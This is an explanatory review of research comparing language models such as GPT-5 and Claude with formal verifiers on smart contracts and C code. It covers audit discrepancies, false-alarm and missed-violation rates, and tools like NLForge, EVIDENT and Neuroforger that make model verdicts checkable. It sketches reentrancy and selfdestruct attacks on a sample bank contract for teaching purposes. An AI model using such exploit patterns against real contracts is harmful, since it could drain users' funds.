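Suppose that the property is that the bank always holds at least as much ETH as any one customer's credit. This is true, because every deposit and withdrawal changes the bank's ETH and the customer's credit by the same amount. A verifier that examines one transaction at a time assumes the property beforehand and checks it afterwards:

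```
                      credit of A    credit of B    ETH in the bank
before                     5              5                5
after B withdraws 5        5              0                0
```

The first line satisfies the property, since neither credit exceeds 5, and the second line breaks it. But the state in the first line can never occur, because deposits of 5 and 5 would have put 10 ETH in the bank. Removing the false alarm requires adding a stronger invariant to the specification, that the bank's ETH covers the sum of all credits, and this invariant must also be proved.

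Certora could raise another false alarm when trying to prove the property if its analysis includes cases where the bank calls itself, which the code rules out. If the bank could deposit its own ETH with itself, it would record a new credit without receiving new money.

When Certora reports a violation, someone has to check whether the state it gives is reachable, which often takes a long manual analysis. SolCMC instead tries to supply a full sequence of transactions starting from deployment. The paper *SolCMC* describes the tool's direct translation of Solidity into logical constraints as an advantage for producing counterexamples, but Bartoletti and colleagues got no counterexample from the tool in most of their experiments.

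### A deposit in the middle of a withdrawal

Over-approximation should only cause false alarms, but Certora also missed 58 violations, including one in the Bank contract. The violated property is that a successful call to `withdraw` leaves every credit except the caller's unchanged. It looks obviously true because the only credit `withdraw` changes is `credits[msg.sender]`.

However, the caller can itself be a contract, and sending ETH to a contract runs that contract's code. GPT-5 described an attack with two contracts, A with a credit of 10 and B with none:

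1. A calls `withdraw(10)`. The bank sets A's credit to 0 and sends 10 ETH.
2. The arrival of the ETH starts a function in A, which passes 1 ETH to B and tells B to deposit it.
3. B calls `deposit`, and its credit rises from 0 to 1.
4. A's function ends, and `withdraw` finishes successfully.

B's credit changes during A's withdrawal, so the property fails. Certora reported that it holds. SolCMC returned "unknown" with the solver Z3 and "violated" with the solver Eldarica, but gave no counterexample. Bartoletti and Lipparini later had GPT-5 write an attack of this kind as a runnable test, and the attack worked.

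Nobody loses money in this attack, because B paid for its new credit. The mistaken proof is still dangerous if it leads a developer to believe that no other code can interfere during a withdrawal. Attackers have used this kind of interference, known as reentrancy, to empty contracts that send money before they update their records.

### Where GPT-5 went wrong

GPT-5 found that attack, but common causes of its missed violations included calls like the one in `withdraw`, forced transfers of ETH, and integer overflows. GPT-5 handled all these features correctly in most tasks, so its errors are hard to predict from the code alone.

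The overflows were mostly in PaymentSplitter, which comes from a template by the software company OpenZeppelin. To calculate a payment, the template multiplies all the ETH received by the shareholder's number of shares and then divides by the total number of shares. If the product is too large for a 256-bit integer, the payment fails, which could violate a property that shareholders can always collect their money. An overflow would take about 10^51 shares even if the contract had received all the ETH in existence, but a property about every execution has to cover that case.

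A forced transfer uses `selfdestruct`, an instruction that sends all of a contract's ETH to an address of its choice. If the address belongs to another contract, that contract cannot refuse the money, and none of its code runs. Consider the property that a successful `withdraw(amount)` lowers the bank's ETH by exactly `amount`. An attacker could write a contract with this function, which runs when the contract receives ETH:

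```solidity
receive() external payable {
    selfdestruct(bank);
}
```

Suppose this contract has a credit of 10 ETH at the bank and no other money. When it withdraws the 10 ETH, the payment triggers `receive`, and `selfdestruct` sends the ETH straight back. The withdrawal succeeds and the credit is gone, but the bank holds as much ETH as before, so the property fails.

Now replace the two lines in `withdraw` that make and check the payment with this one:

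```solidity
payable(msg.sender).transfer(amount);
```

The property now holds, so a verdict of "violated" on this version would be a false alarm. With `call`, the recipient's code can use nearly all the gas left in the transaction, but `transfer` gives it only 2,300 units. Executing `selfdestruct` takes at least 5,000, so the attacker's function runs out of gas and the whole withdrawal fails. Making a deposit would also take too much gas.

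Bartoletti and colleagues report that GPT-5 often made this mistake about `transfer`. (They write that it does not carry enough "ETH" for a `selfdestruct`, but presumably mean gas.) Their prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to ignore gas costs. They meant the fees that users pay, but a model that took the instruction more broadly would also ignore the gas limit that makes the property true.

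### Explanations for right and wrong verdicts

The team also graded 304 of GPT-5's explanations by hand, judging whether each was free of logical errors, whether it included every necessary assumption or step, and whether GPT-5 had understood the property. For a counterexample, being free of logical errors means that each step can be executed.

| GPT-5's verdict | Explanations | No logical error | Nothing necessary missing | Property understood |
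|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 273 | 271 | 247 | 271 |
| Wrong | 31 | 15 | 18 | 22 |

Checking an explanation for logical errors is a good test of its verdict, but it would have missed almost half of the wrong verdicts in the sample. Of the 18 explanations that contained a logical error, 16 supported a wrong verdict. Of the 286 without one, 15 did, or about 5%. Those 15 left something out or misread the property, so a reader who checked only the logic of each step would have accepted them.

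Readers could more often detect GPT-4's wrong verdicts from its explanations. On the Bank contract, 33 of the 35 explanations supporting a wrong verdict contained logical errors.

The graders were experts in Solidity verification who had worked out the right answers themselves, and they acknowledge that the grading is partly subjective. A developer without that expertise or those answers would probably catch fewer mistakes. The sample also leans towards the simple contracts, with only 37 explanations from PaymentSplitter and LendingProtocol.

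### Two commercial audits

To test GPT-5 on code in real use, Bartoletti and colleagues used two audits published by the company Certora. One covers Safe, a smart contract wallet. According to Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025), this audit ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and included more than 40 contracts. The other covers infiniFi, which accepts deposits of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price, and pays a yield on them. Certora says that audit ran from March to May 2025 and found problems including rounding errors in how yield was distributed. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, before either audit began.

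The reports describe each property in English and link it to a formal specification, but GPT-5 received only the English description. The contracts run to thousands of lines, so the team could not establish ground truth for every property. Instead, it investigated each case where GPT-5 and the Prover disagreed.

| Reason for the disagreement | Safe | infiniFi |
|---|---|---|
| The English description does not match the specification | 7 | 5 |
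| The Prover analysed an altered contract | 6 | 0 |
| The proof depends on an unstated cryptographic assumption | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 missed a violation | 0 | 3 |
| The Prover's counterexample may be unreachable | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

In the 12 cases of mismatch, the Prover had verified the specification, but the English description stated a stronger property. GPT-5 answered "violated", and the team confirmed that this was correct for the properties as described. Four of the Safe specifications assume that a certain call succeeds, which the descriptions omit. In one infiniFi property, the description says "greater than" where the specification says "greater than or equal to". After the team corrected the descriptions, GPT-5's answers matched the Prover's results.

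The six cases of an altered contract are more serious, because reading the specifications would not have revealed them. The company had run the Prover on a version of Safe without delegate calls. A delegate call runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, which lets that code overwrite anything the wallet stores. GPT-5 used delegate calls to break six properties, and the team confirmed that these violations are possible in the original contract. The report did not mention the alteration, and the team found it only by inspecting the Prover's run. Safe offers delegate calls as a feature that its owners can authorise, so the violations may not be a weakness in the wallet, but the published statement that these six properties hold is false for the contract that people use.

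The cryptographic case concerns a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The property holds only if two different inputs never produce the same number. Pairs of inputs that produce the same number must exist, although nobody is expected to find one. GPT-5 answered "unknown", while the Prover assumes internally that no such pair will occur.

Bartoletti and colleagues write that the infiniFi report contains 47 properties, 41 verified and 8 refuted, but 41 and 8 add up to 49. Their appendix describes only seven refuted properties, four on which GPT-5 disagreed and three on which it agreed, which would make the total 48. At least one of the published numbers is therefore wrong. The nine disagreements are 18% or 19% of the properties, depending on the total.

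GPT-5 did worst on the seven refuted properties. For one of them, the Prover's counterexample is a state in which a single user has a reward weight of 1.5 × 10^18 while the total for all users is 1.33 × 10^18. The specification was supposed to exclude such states, but it compares the two weights after scaling and rounding, when both equal 4. Neither GPT-5 nor the team found a way to reach this state, and the team suspects that the specification should have compared the original numbers.

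For each of the other six, GPT-5 could produce a sequence of transactions that leads from deployment to the Prover's state, once it had been shown that state. On its own it had done much worse:

- It missed three violations. Two involved hooks, functions that a contract calls automatically when a certain event occurs, and GPT-5 found both after the team added "Pay attention to hooks" to the prompt. The third was due to rounding.
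- It gave the right verdict on two properties for the wrong reason, because its counterexamples contained arithmetic errors. When the team told it to write numbers out in full, it changed both verdicts to "holds", which was wrong.
- It found one violation with a counterexample similar to the Prover's.

GPT-5 had therefore found only one of the six by sound reasoning before the team gave it hints. The team counted four cases of arithmetic errors, all with numbers in scientific notation. In one, GPT-5 divided 6 × 10^18 by 3 × 10^18 and got 2 × 10^18 instead of 2. But on LendingProtocol, the team had found it very good at reasoning about multiplication and division. The Prover does better when a violation depends on the last digits of a very large number.

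### When the model and the tool disagree

When GPT-5 and Certora gave different verdicts on the 494 tasks for Certora, GPT-5 was right at least 73% of the time, so siding with the formal tool would usually have been wrong. This minimum follows from their error counts. Certora was wrong 114 times and GPT-5 42 times, and if both give a verdict and the verdicts differ, exactly one is right. If they never made the same mistake, they disagreed on up to 156 tasks, and GPT-5 was right on 114 of them, or 73%. Every shared mistake removes one error from each side, which makes GPT-5's share larger. The same calculation for SolCMC gives at least 61%.

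These percentages depend on how many of the properties fail. On the benchmark, where about half fail, GPT-5 would be right in 58 of the 76 cases (76%) in which it answers "violated" and Certora answers "holds", assuming again that they share no mistakes. If only 50 of 1,000 properties failed, as might be the case for carefully reviewed code, then at the same error rates Certora would miss about 12 violations and GPT-5 would raise about 67 false alarms. GPT-5 would then be right in only 15% of these disagreements.

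In the audits, by contrast, the team sided with GPT-5 in all 18 cases where it answered "violated" and the Prover had answered "holds", although one of GPT-5's counterexamples first needed its arithmetic corrected. But the team found no case in which the Prover had misjudged the specification and code it was given. The Prover had checked something different from what the published description stated. Someone who faces such a disagreement should therefore first compare the specification with its description, and the analysed code with the code that will be deployed.

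The two can also be wrong when they agree. Of the 238 properties that fail in the Certora tasks, both could have missed anywhere from 0 to 24. If their mistakes were unrelated, the number would be about six, but it may well be higher because code that runs in the middle of a payment misled both of them.

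## Memory safety judged function by function: few missed violations, many false alarms

In the C and Solidity studies, a model read a whole program and gave one verdict. NLForge, a research system from May 2026, has the model go through a C program one function at a time, describing in English what each function needs and does. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NLForge found 1,262 of 1,266 violations but raised false alarms on 354 of 1,520 safe programs. By contrast, when Bayer and colleagues questioned models directly about C code, the models missed seven violations for every false alarm.

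### Specifications in English

NLForge starts with the functions that call no others and works up to `main`. For each function, the model writes several short summaries in ordinary English, using a fixed form. One lists the memory the function reserves, another the memory it releases, and a third what it always initialises. A fourth states the preconditions, or what a caller must guarantee for the function to run safely, such as a non-null pointer or a buffer of at least a given size.

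In a last pass, the model assumes that the function's own preconditions hold and looks for anything that can still go wrong. It also checks whether the function meets the preconditions of every function it calls. Any that the function cannot guarantee by itself become preconditions for its callers to meet. This pass follows the pattern of Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving statements of the form "if this is true before the code runs, that is true afterwards".

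This small program, written here as an illustration, shows what the summaries are for:

```c
char *new_name(void)
{
    return malloc(20);
}

void discard(char *name)
{
    free(name);
}

int main(void)
{
    char *name = new_name();
    discard(name);
    name[0] = 'A';
    return 0;
}
```

NLForge has no source code for the library functions `malloc` and `free`, so the model summarises them from their documented behaviour. The summary of `new_name` should record that it reserves 20 bytes and returns a pointer to them, or may return a null pointer if no memory is available. The summary of `discard` should record that it releases the memory `name` points to, and that the caller must not have released it already. When the model reaches `main`, these summaries are enough to show that the program writes to memory it has just released, which violates the property.

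Swapping the middle two lines of `main` fixes this fault, because the program then writes to the memory before releasing it. But according to the summary, `new_name` may still return a null pointer, and `main` never checks for one, so the model could report a null dereference. That report would be a false alarm under SV-COMP's rules, which assume that `malloc` never fails.

A conventional verifier would use a solver to check whether code meets its specifications. NLForge uses a language model both to write the specifications and to check the code against them, so an error in one specification can affect the judgment of every function that relies on it.

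### The programs, models and tools

NLForge's developers tested it on a selection of SV-COMP 2026 tasks, with the competition's labels as ground truth. The tasks cover memory safety, memory cleanup and integer overflow, and fall into three families:

| Family | Violated | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 921 | 928 | 1,849 |
| Data structures | 259 | 569 | 828 |
| Control flow | 86 | 23 | 109 |

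Juliet is a collection of short synthetic programs, each built around a known type of weakness, such as releasing the same memory twice. The data-structure programs handle arrays, linked lists and other memory reserved while the program runs. The control-flow programs are generally the most complex and include code from device drivers and the encryption library OpenSSL. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* nevertheless describes the categories outside its software-systems group, which include all three families, as rather "academic" or synthesised examples.

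The developers ran NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a compressed Qwen3.5-27B that fit on a single desktop graphics card. They compared its results with the official results of CPAchecker, Symbiotic and UAutomizer, the three best tools for memory safety in the 2026 competition.

| Model or tool | Right | Missed violations | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
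| CPAchecker | 2,539 | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2,483 | 2 | 0 | 301 |
| NLForge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,428 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge, GPT-5.4 | 2,391 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| NLForge, Qwen3.5-27B | 2,371 | 85 | 330 | 0 |
| NLForge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,256 | 106 | 424 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 1,891 | 0 | 0 | 895 |

Of Sonnet's 1,616 "violated" verdicts, 1,262 were right, a precision of 78%. It wrongly flagged 23% of the safe programs. If only 5% of programs contained a violation, and Sonnet's rates of false alarms and missed violations stayed the same, about 18% of its warnings would be right. Only 4 of its 1,170 "holds" verdicts were wrong. GPT-5.4 raised the fewest false alarms of the four models, but 11% of its "holds" verdicts were wrong.

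CPAchecker and Symbiotic gave more correct verdicts than any model, even though every model answered every task. CPAchecker gave no answer on 9% of the tasks, Symbiotic on 11% and UAutomizer on 32%, counting both timeouts and other failures to reach a verdict.

### Results by family

| Family | Missed by Sonnet | False alarms by Sonnet | No answer: CPAchecker | No answer: Symbiotic | No answer: UAutomizer |
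|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0 | 98 (11%) | 0 | 15 | 512 |
| Data structures | 4 (2%) | 251 (44%) | 246 | 276 | 377 |
| Control flow | 0 | 5 (22%) | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Data structures were hard for both the models and the tools. About half of Sonnet's warnings on these programs were wrong, and the other three models flagged between 32% and 41% of the safe ones. A reviewer has to work out from the source code which pointers refer to the same memory and which function should free it. CPAchecker decided every Juliet task but gave no answer on 30% of the data-structure tasks.

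The models could therefore add the most in this family. Sonnet found 255 of the violations and CPAchecker 168, so Sonnet found at least 87 that CPAchecker left undecided. CPAchecker also proved 414 of the 569 safe programs safe, so if a team ran it first and gave Sonnet only the undecided programs, Sonnet could raise at most 155 false alarms instead of 251.

Juliet makes up two thirds of the tasks, and Sonnet's perfect detection rate there may be partly due to the programs' names. In the original Juliet collection, the names of faulty functions contain "bad" and those of correct functions contain "good". NLForge's prompts include function names and file paths, so Sonnet could have used them to identify the faulty functions unless someone had replaced the original names.

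### A contradiction in the labels

The developers use "positive" inconsistently, which affects whether an error counts as a missed violation or a false alarm. They define a positive as a program that satisfies the property, which would make Sonnet's 354 "false positives" missed violations. But in their discussion, they use "positive" to mean a violation. Their scoring formula is consistent with that second meaning, since it deducts 32 points for a "false negative", and SV-COMP reserves that deduction for missed violations. The figures above use the second meaning.

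SV-COMP (2026) lists 458 safe and 245 violated memory-safety tasks for arrays, linked lists and other heap programs. NLForge's 569 negatives and 259 positives for data structures fit these counts only if the negatives are mostly safe programs.

The other two families fit less well. The official memory-safety category that contains the control-flow programs has 90 safe tasks and only 15 violations, but NLForge's control-flow family has 86 positives. Overflow tasks might account for the difference.

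UAutomizer's score on Juliet provides a rough test of whether NLForge's positives are violations or safe programs. The tool solved 48% of NLForge's positives and 96% of its negatives. At those rates, it would have earned about 3,650 points in the official Juliet category for memory safety if positives are violations, and about 3,150 if they are safe programs. According to SV-COMP, it earned 3,151. NLForge used a different selection of tasks, so the match may be a coincidence.

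If the labels of both families were reversed, Sonnet would have missed 107 violations (9%) and raised 251 false alarms (16%). False alarms would still outnumber misses, but "few missed violations" would no longer be a good description. The false alarms on data structures are the most reliable part of the result.

### Why the errors lean the other way

The difference from direct questioning could come from the division into functions, the prompts, the models or the programs. NLForge's developers isolated the first of these for three models by also running them on the same tasks without the division. These are the results for data structures:

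| Model | Missed, undivided | Missed, by function | False alarms, undivided | False alarms, by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (5%) | 6 (2%) | 110 (23%) | 206 (43%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 130 (52%) | 57 (23%) | 42 (9%) | 139 (29%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26 (10%) | 65 (26%) | 176 (37%) | 177 (37%) |

Judging programs function by function instead of whole reduced missed violations from 301 to 216 and raised false alarms from 863 to 948 across all three families and all three models. On whole programs, Qwen had more missed violations than false alarms, and dividing the programs reversed this. Sonnet and Gemini already had more false alarms than missed violations on whole programs, so something other than the division must have caused much of that imbalance. Dividing the programs nearly doubled Sonnet's false alarms and more than doubled Gemini's missed violations. The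 Juliet runs were incomplete at that point, and the developers did not include GPT-5.4 in this comparison.

Checking each function separately may increase false alarms because it gives the model more chances to raise one. If a single warning marks a program as violated and the model wrongly warns about 3% of safe functions, a safe program with ten functions would have a 26% chance of a false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. Summaries can also cause false alarms by omitting conditions. If a function frees memory only in some cases and its summary leaves that out, every later use of that memory looks like a fault. The developers mention overgeneralised summaries as a risk but have not measured how many false alarms these cause.

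The prompts differ as well. Bayer and colleagues asked whether the code "would run correctly" and told the models that `malloc` always succeeds and that reading uninitialised memory is acceptable. NLForge's prompts tell the model to list problems, including null dereferences and uses of uninitialised memory. A model following them may report faults that SV-COMP does not count. This could explain why Sonnet raised many false alarms even on undivided programs, but testing it would require running the same model on the same programs with both sets of instructions.

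Differences in the models and programs tested are also hard to rule out. Bayer and colleagues report that the closest match in the earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made errors on 13.5% of memory-safety violations and 5.5% of safe programs. Sonnet 4.6 is a newer model, and the two studies drew different samples from different editions of SV-COMP. Nobody has published a comparison that changes only one of these factors.

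### A bug finder, not yet a verifier

NLForge's developers conclude that the system is useful for finding bugs and deciding which code to examine first, but cannot replace a sound verifier. They call current language-model verifiers "decision-support tools" and consider missed violations particularly dangerous, because developers may trust software that still contains serious faults. Sonnet missed only four violations by their count, but its "holds" verdict is still not a proof, because nothing in the output distinguishes those four verdicts from the 1,166 correct ones.

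Under SV-COMP's scoring rules, without the competition's weighting of categories, the verifier CPAchecker would score 3,904 of a possible 4,306 points on these tasks. Sonnet would score −2,198, almost entirely because of its false alarms. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but would score −5,279 because it missed 165 violations.

For bug finding, an unanswered task can be worse than a false alarm if someone has time to examine the warnings. The developers propose storing the function summaries so that, after a code change, the model needs to re-examine only the affected functions. They also want to combine the summaries with symbolic checks and improve how the system handles data structures and calls whose target is not clear from the code.

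## Making the model's verdict checkable: warnings, reasoning steps and counterexamples

Users could not tell from NLForge's output which of its "holds" verdicts were wrong. Other research groups have the model produce something that a conventional tool can test, such as a small program to analyse or an attack to run. The tool can often confirm a "violated" verdict by running the program, but no single run can confirm that a property holds.

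### Models that dismiss warnings

A static analyser examines code without running it, and on a large system it reports many faults that cannot happen. Several recent tools use a language model to sort the real warnings from the false ones. Dismissing a warning amounts to a verdict of "holds", meaning that no execution can cause the reported fault, so a wrong dismissal is a missed violation.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested such tools on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. The labels come from earlier papers and the team's own review, not from proofs. In two of the tools, the model decides whether to dismiss a warning. These are BugLens, a filter that some of the same researchers had built earlier, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the entire kernel source.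 Both dismissed confirmed bugs with every model the team tried.

One bug in an audio driver shows how reasonable a wrong dismissal can look. In this shortened version, `value` holds 64-bit integers that a user program supplies:

```c
int items[16];

int put(struct control *u)
{
    if (u->value[0] > 16)
        return -EINVAL;
    int n = u->value[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = u->value[i];
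    return 0;
}
```

A user program can get past the test that appears to limit `n` to 16, the number of items the array can hold. If the program supplies −4,294,967,279, the value passes the test because it is less than 16. But `n` stores only the lowest 32 bits of this number, which equal 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end. A model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked the bug, although the vendor had a patch for it.

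### A harness for the analyser

Frama-C/Eva, a sound static analyser for C, can find this fault because it tracks every possible value through the test and the conversion. But running it precisely on a whole kernel driver is impractical, and the function on its own lacks the objects the kernel would have set up.

The team's own system, EVIDENT, uses a language model to fill that gap by writing a harness, a small C program that creates the objects, supplies the inputs and calls the driver's code. Eva analyses the harness together with the driver. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva shows that the reported fault cannot occur in this combined program.

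The model can still hide a bug by writing a bad harness. If it expects `value[0]` to lie between 0 and 16 and writes that range into the harness, Eva will correctly prove the harness safe while the driver remains vulnerable. EVIDENT therefore makes the model give each numeric input the full range of its C type. Three checks look for other mistakes, all of which occurred in the team's runs:

- The input-range check compares an input's possible values just after the harness sets it with those just before the driver's code starts. One harness set an index correctly but then returned early if the index was too large, which removed the very values that could cause the fault.
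- The sink check tests whether the analysis gets as far as the operation named in the warning. One harness built an object with the wrong layout, so Eva stopped at an invalid access before it reached that operation. It raised no alarm there because it had never analysed it.
- The path check tests whether the analysis covers the intermediate steps listed in the warning. One harness left out a callback function, and the driver took a fallback route to the same operation.

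When a check fails, the model can revise the harness. The warning stays open for a person to inspect if the model runs out of attempts, or if Eva cannot rule out the fault or does not finish.

These are the results for all the models:

| Model | Method | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Confirmed bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
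| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |

With GPT-5.5, BugLens leaves 59 warnings for people to read, and EVIDENT leaves 98. Reading the extra 39 would reveal the 14 bugs that BugLens dismissed. BugLens still has the higher overall accuracy, 76.5% compared with 71% for EVIDENT, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it misses these bugs.

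The weakest model gained the most from the analyser. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini used BugLens to establish that a loop's count could not exceed a constant, but it did not check whether the array had that many entries. Both numbers were 18, so the warning was false, but BugLens kept it. With EVIDENT, the same model only had to build the harness, and Eva compared the numbers.

EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 still kept 58 false alarms. In 22 of these, the code contained the necessary safety checks, but Eva was not precise enough to use them. In 21, the analysis relied on simplified stand-ins for functions the driver calls, and the stand-ins left out limits the real functions enforce.

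### Giving the model the last word

To find out which restrictions mattered, Li and colleagues removed them in turn, using GPT-5.5 throughout:

| Who sets the inputs' range | Harness checks | Who decides | False alarms dismissed | Confirmed bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| The C type | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| The C type | Yes | The model | 98 | 4 |
| The C type | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

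Most of the protection came from no longer letting the model choose the input values. Eight of the nine bugs in the first row were missed because the model had chosen too narrow a range of inputs. The harness checks caught the mistake behind the one bug in the second row.

In the third row, GPT-5.5 received the finished harness, Eva's results and the kernel source before deciding. It dismissed four confirmed bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it was wrong about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it judged the flagged operation safe. It also dismissed four fewer false alarms than Eva did, so its judgment brought no benefit to offset the missed bugs.

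The zero in the last row is encouraging but comes from a small sample. A system that misses 7% of bugs on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none in a sample of 40 independent bugs. These bugs are not independent, because 39 of them come from two driver modules. The team also developed the three checks using harnesses that another model had written for the same 200 warnings, although it finalized the checks before the evaluation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a harness could hide a bug in a way none of the checks covers. When EVIDENT dismisses a warning, the proof therefore covers only the harness, and the checks provide evidence that the harness represents the driver.

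### Checking the steps of an explanation

A different approach tests the model's reasoning without changing its answer. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an agent, a language model that can search a code base and open files before it answers.

They first looked at how the agent goes wrong. In one example, a loop searches a string from a given starting position:

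```c
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

In several runs, the agent wrongly called the access `str[i]` safe because the loop checks that `i` is less than `len`. C evaluates the condition from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before that check. If `start` is greater than `len`, the first read is out of bounds. In another example, the agent accepted the test `index < len` as sufficient, although `index` can be negative. It answered the same questions correctly in other runs.

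The method turns the agent's explanation into facts and rules in a form of Datalog, a logic programming language. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should only ever output zeros:

```c
int a = 0;
int d = 2;
output(d);
int c = a;
output(c);
```

The facts are that `a` is zero, `d` is nonzero, `c` is a copy of `a`, and the program outputs `d` and `c`. Under one rule, the program is unsafe if it outputs a nonzero variable. The Datalog engine derives from the facts about `d` that the program is unsafe.

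A complete check would establish both that the code supports the agent's claims and that the claims support its answer. Sistla and colleagues check only the second and leave the first to future work. If the agent had falsely claimed that `d` is zero, the engine would have found no violation and the explanation would have passed. Another language model extracts the claims from the agent's prose, which can also introduce errors.

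The team tried the method on 20 uninitialized-variable errors already found by a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The check validated the agent's reasoning in 13 cases. A developer would have to read the other seven explanations, which may still be right. In another 20 cases, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent, and it was wrong in eight. The check caught six of these errors but missed two false claims of equivalence.

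### Counterexamples that have to run

Neuroforger, the tool that Bartoletti and Lipparini built for smart contracts, accepts a model's claim of a violation only if the attack works. The user writes the specification in GATE, an extension of Solidity with placeholders for unknown contracts, transactions and values. For the Bank contract, the property that a withdrawal leaves other customers' credits unchanged looks roughly like this:

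```solidity
abstract contracts[] helpers;        // any contracts the attack needs

function test_violation() public {
    abstract transaction[] history;  // anything that happens first
    abstract address user;
    abstract address sender;
    abstract uint amount;

    uint creditBefore = bank.credits(user);
    vm.prank(sender);                // the next call comes from sender
    bank.withdraw(amount);
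    uint creditAfter = bank.credits(user);

    assertNotEq(sender, user);
    assertNotEq(creditBefore, creditAfter);
}
```

The test's assertions describe a violation of the property. If GPT-5 can fill in the placeholders so that the test runs and every assertion succeeds, someone other than the sender has a different credit after the withdrawal, and the property fails. The test's history starts when the contract is deployed, so the attack has to reach the violation step by step from there, but Certora's counterexamples can begin in a state that the contract never reaches.

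Neuroforger certifies an attack in two steps. First, a type check ensures that GPT-5 has filled each placeholder with only the permitted kind of code. Without this check, GPT-5 could fill a number's placeholder with a number followed by an extra contract call. Forge, a testing tool for Solidity, then runs the result. If either step fails, GPT-5 gets the reason and can try again, up to three times. Neuroforger answers "False" when it has a working attack and "true?" when it does not. The question mark is a reminder that nobody has proved the property.

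In this prototype, a person does the type check by hand, so the certificate is not yet fully automatic. That person has to be careful with one Forge command, which represents a transfer of money but can set a balance to any amount. An attack that used this command to lower the bank's balance would start from a state that no real transfer produces.

Bartoletti and Lipparini tested Neuroforger on versions of the Bank contract. They discarded one task in which a violation exists in theory but would take 2^256 − 1 function calls. These are the results for the remaining 109:

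| | Property fails | Property holds |
|---|---|---|
| "False", with a working attack | 48 | 0 |
| "true?" | 4 | 57 |

Running the attacks prevented false alarms on 11 of the 57 true properties. In each case, GPT-5 first proposed an attack that failed when Forge ran it, and then gave up. Feedback from failed runs also helped GPT-5 find real violations, since 8 of the 48 working attacks came after at least one failed attempt.

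Forge did not help with the four missed violations, because GPT-5 answered "true?" immediately in each case and gave Forge nothing to run. The rate of missed violations was 8%, no better than the 4% that GPT-5 missed on the same contract when it answered in plain English, though the two sets of tasks differ somewhat.

### Violations that no run can confirm

Neuroforger's experiments cover only 22 of the 27 properties for Bank. Two of the other five are strategic properties, such as that customers can always get their money out. Refuting a strategic property requires a proof that, from some state, no sequence of actions achieves the required outcome, and GATE cannot in general express this. Termination is hard to refute for the same reason, which is why the models in Sultan and colleagues' study had to describe the infinite loop in a witness automaton.

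A proof that a machine can check would confirm a verdict of "holds", just as a working attack confirms a violation. Bartoletti and Lipparini leave generating proofs to future research, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

### Assumptions about missing code

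Even a working counterexample can mislead if the model wrote part of the program in which it runs. Models usually see only a fragment of a large code base and have to guess the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, show how much can depend on the guess. They ask whether this function always returns zero:

```c
int f(struct S *s) {
    int *p = s->a;
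    memset(s, 0, sizeof(*s));
    return p[0];
}
```

The call to `memset` fills the structure with zeros. If `a` is an array inside the structure, `p` points to memory that is now zero, and the property holds. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, that memory keeps its old contents, and the function may return any value. Both definitions fit the fragment, so no one can tell whether the property holds without the missing definition of `a`.

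Liu and colleagues call each way of filling in the missing code a completion. A bug report is correct if some reasonable completion has the fault, and a verdict of "safe" is correct if none does. A model will therefore raise false alarms if it allows unreasonable completions and miss violations if it overlooks reasonable ones. The harness that limited an input to values between 0 and 16, for example, excluded reasonable completions.

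In an example of the first, an AI-generated report warned the developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, that an encoded random string might overflow a 40-byte buffer. The code encodes 16 random bytes as 24 characters and checks the length before copying the string. The overflow can happen only if the encoding function, which is outside the fragment, reports the wrong length for the string it returns. One of the developers asked how the length could exceed the buffer.

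To expose such assumptions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the missing code and an input that triggers the reported fault, and then ran the result. It succeeded for 43 of 50 known vulnerabilities. They also tried it on false reports, in three ways. First, the model could invent any missing code that compiles. Next, it had to keep to code it considered plausible. Finally, the researchers added the assumptions that the original developers had made. The table shows how often the model produced a program that really did fail:

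| False reports | Any code | Plausible code | Developers' assumptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 about cURL | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 about solutions to programming contests | 9 | 7 | 0 |

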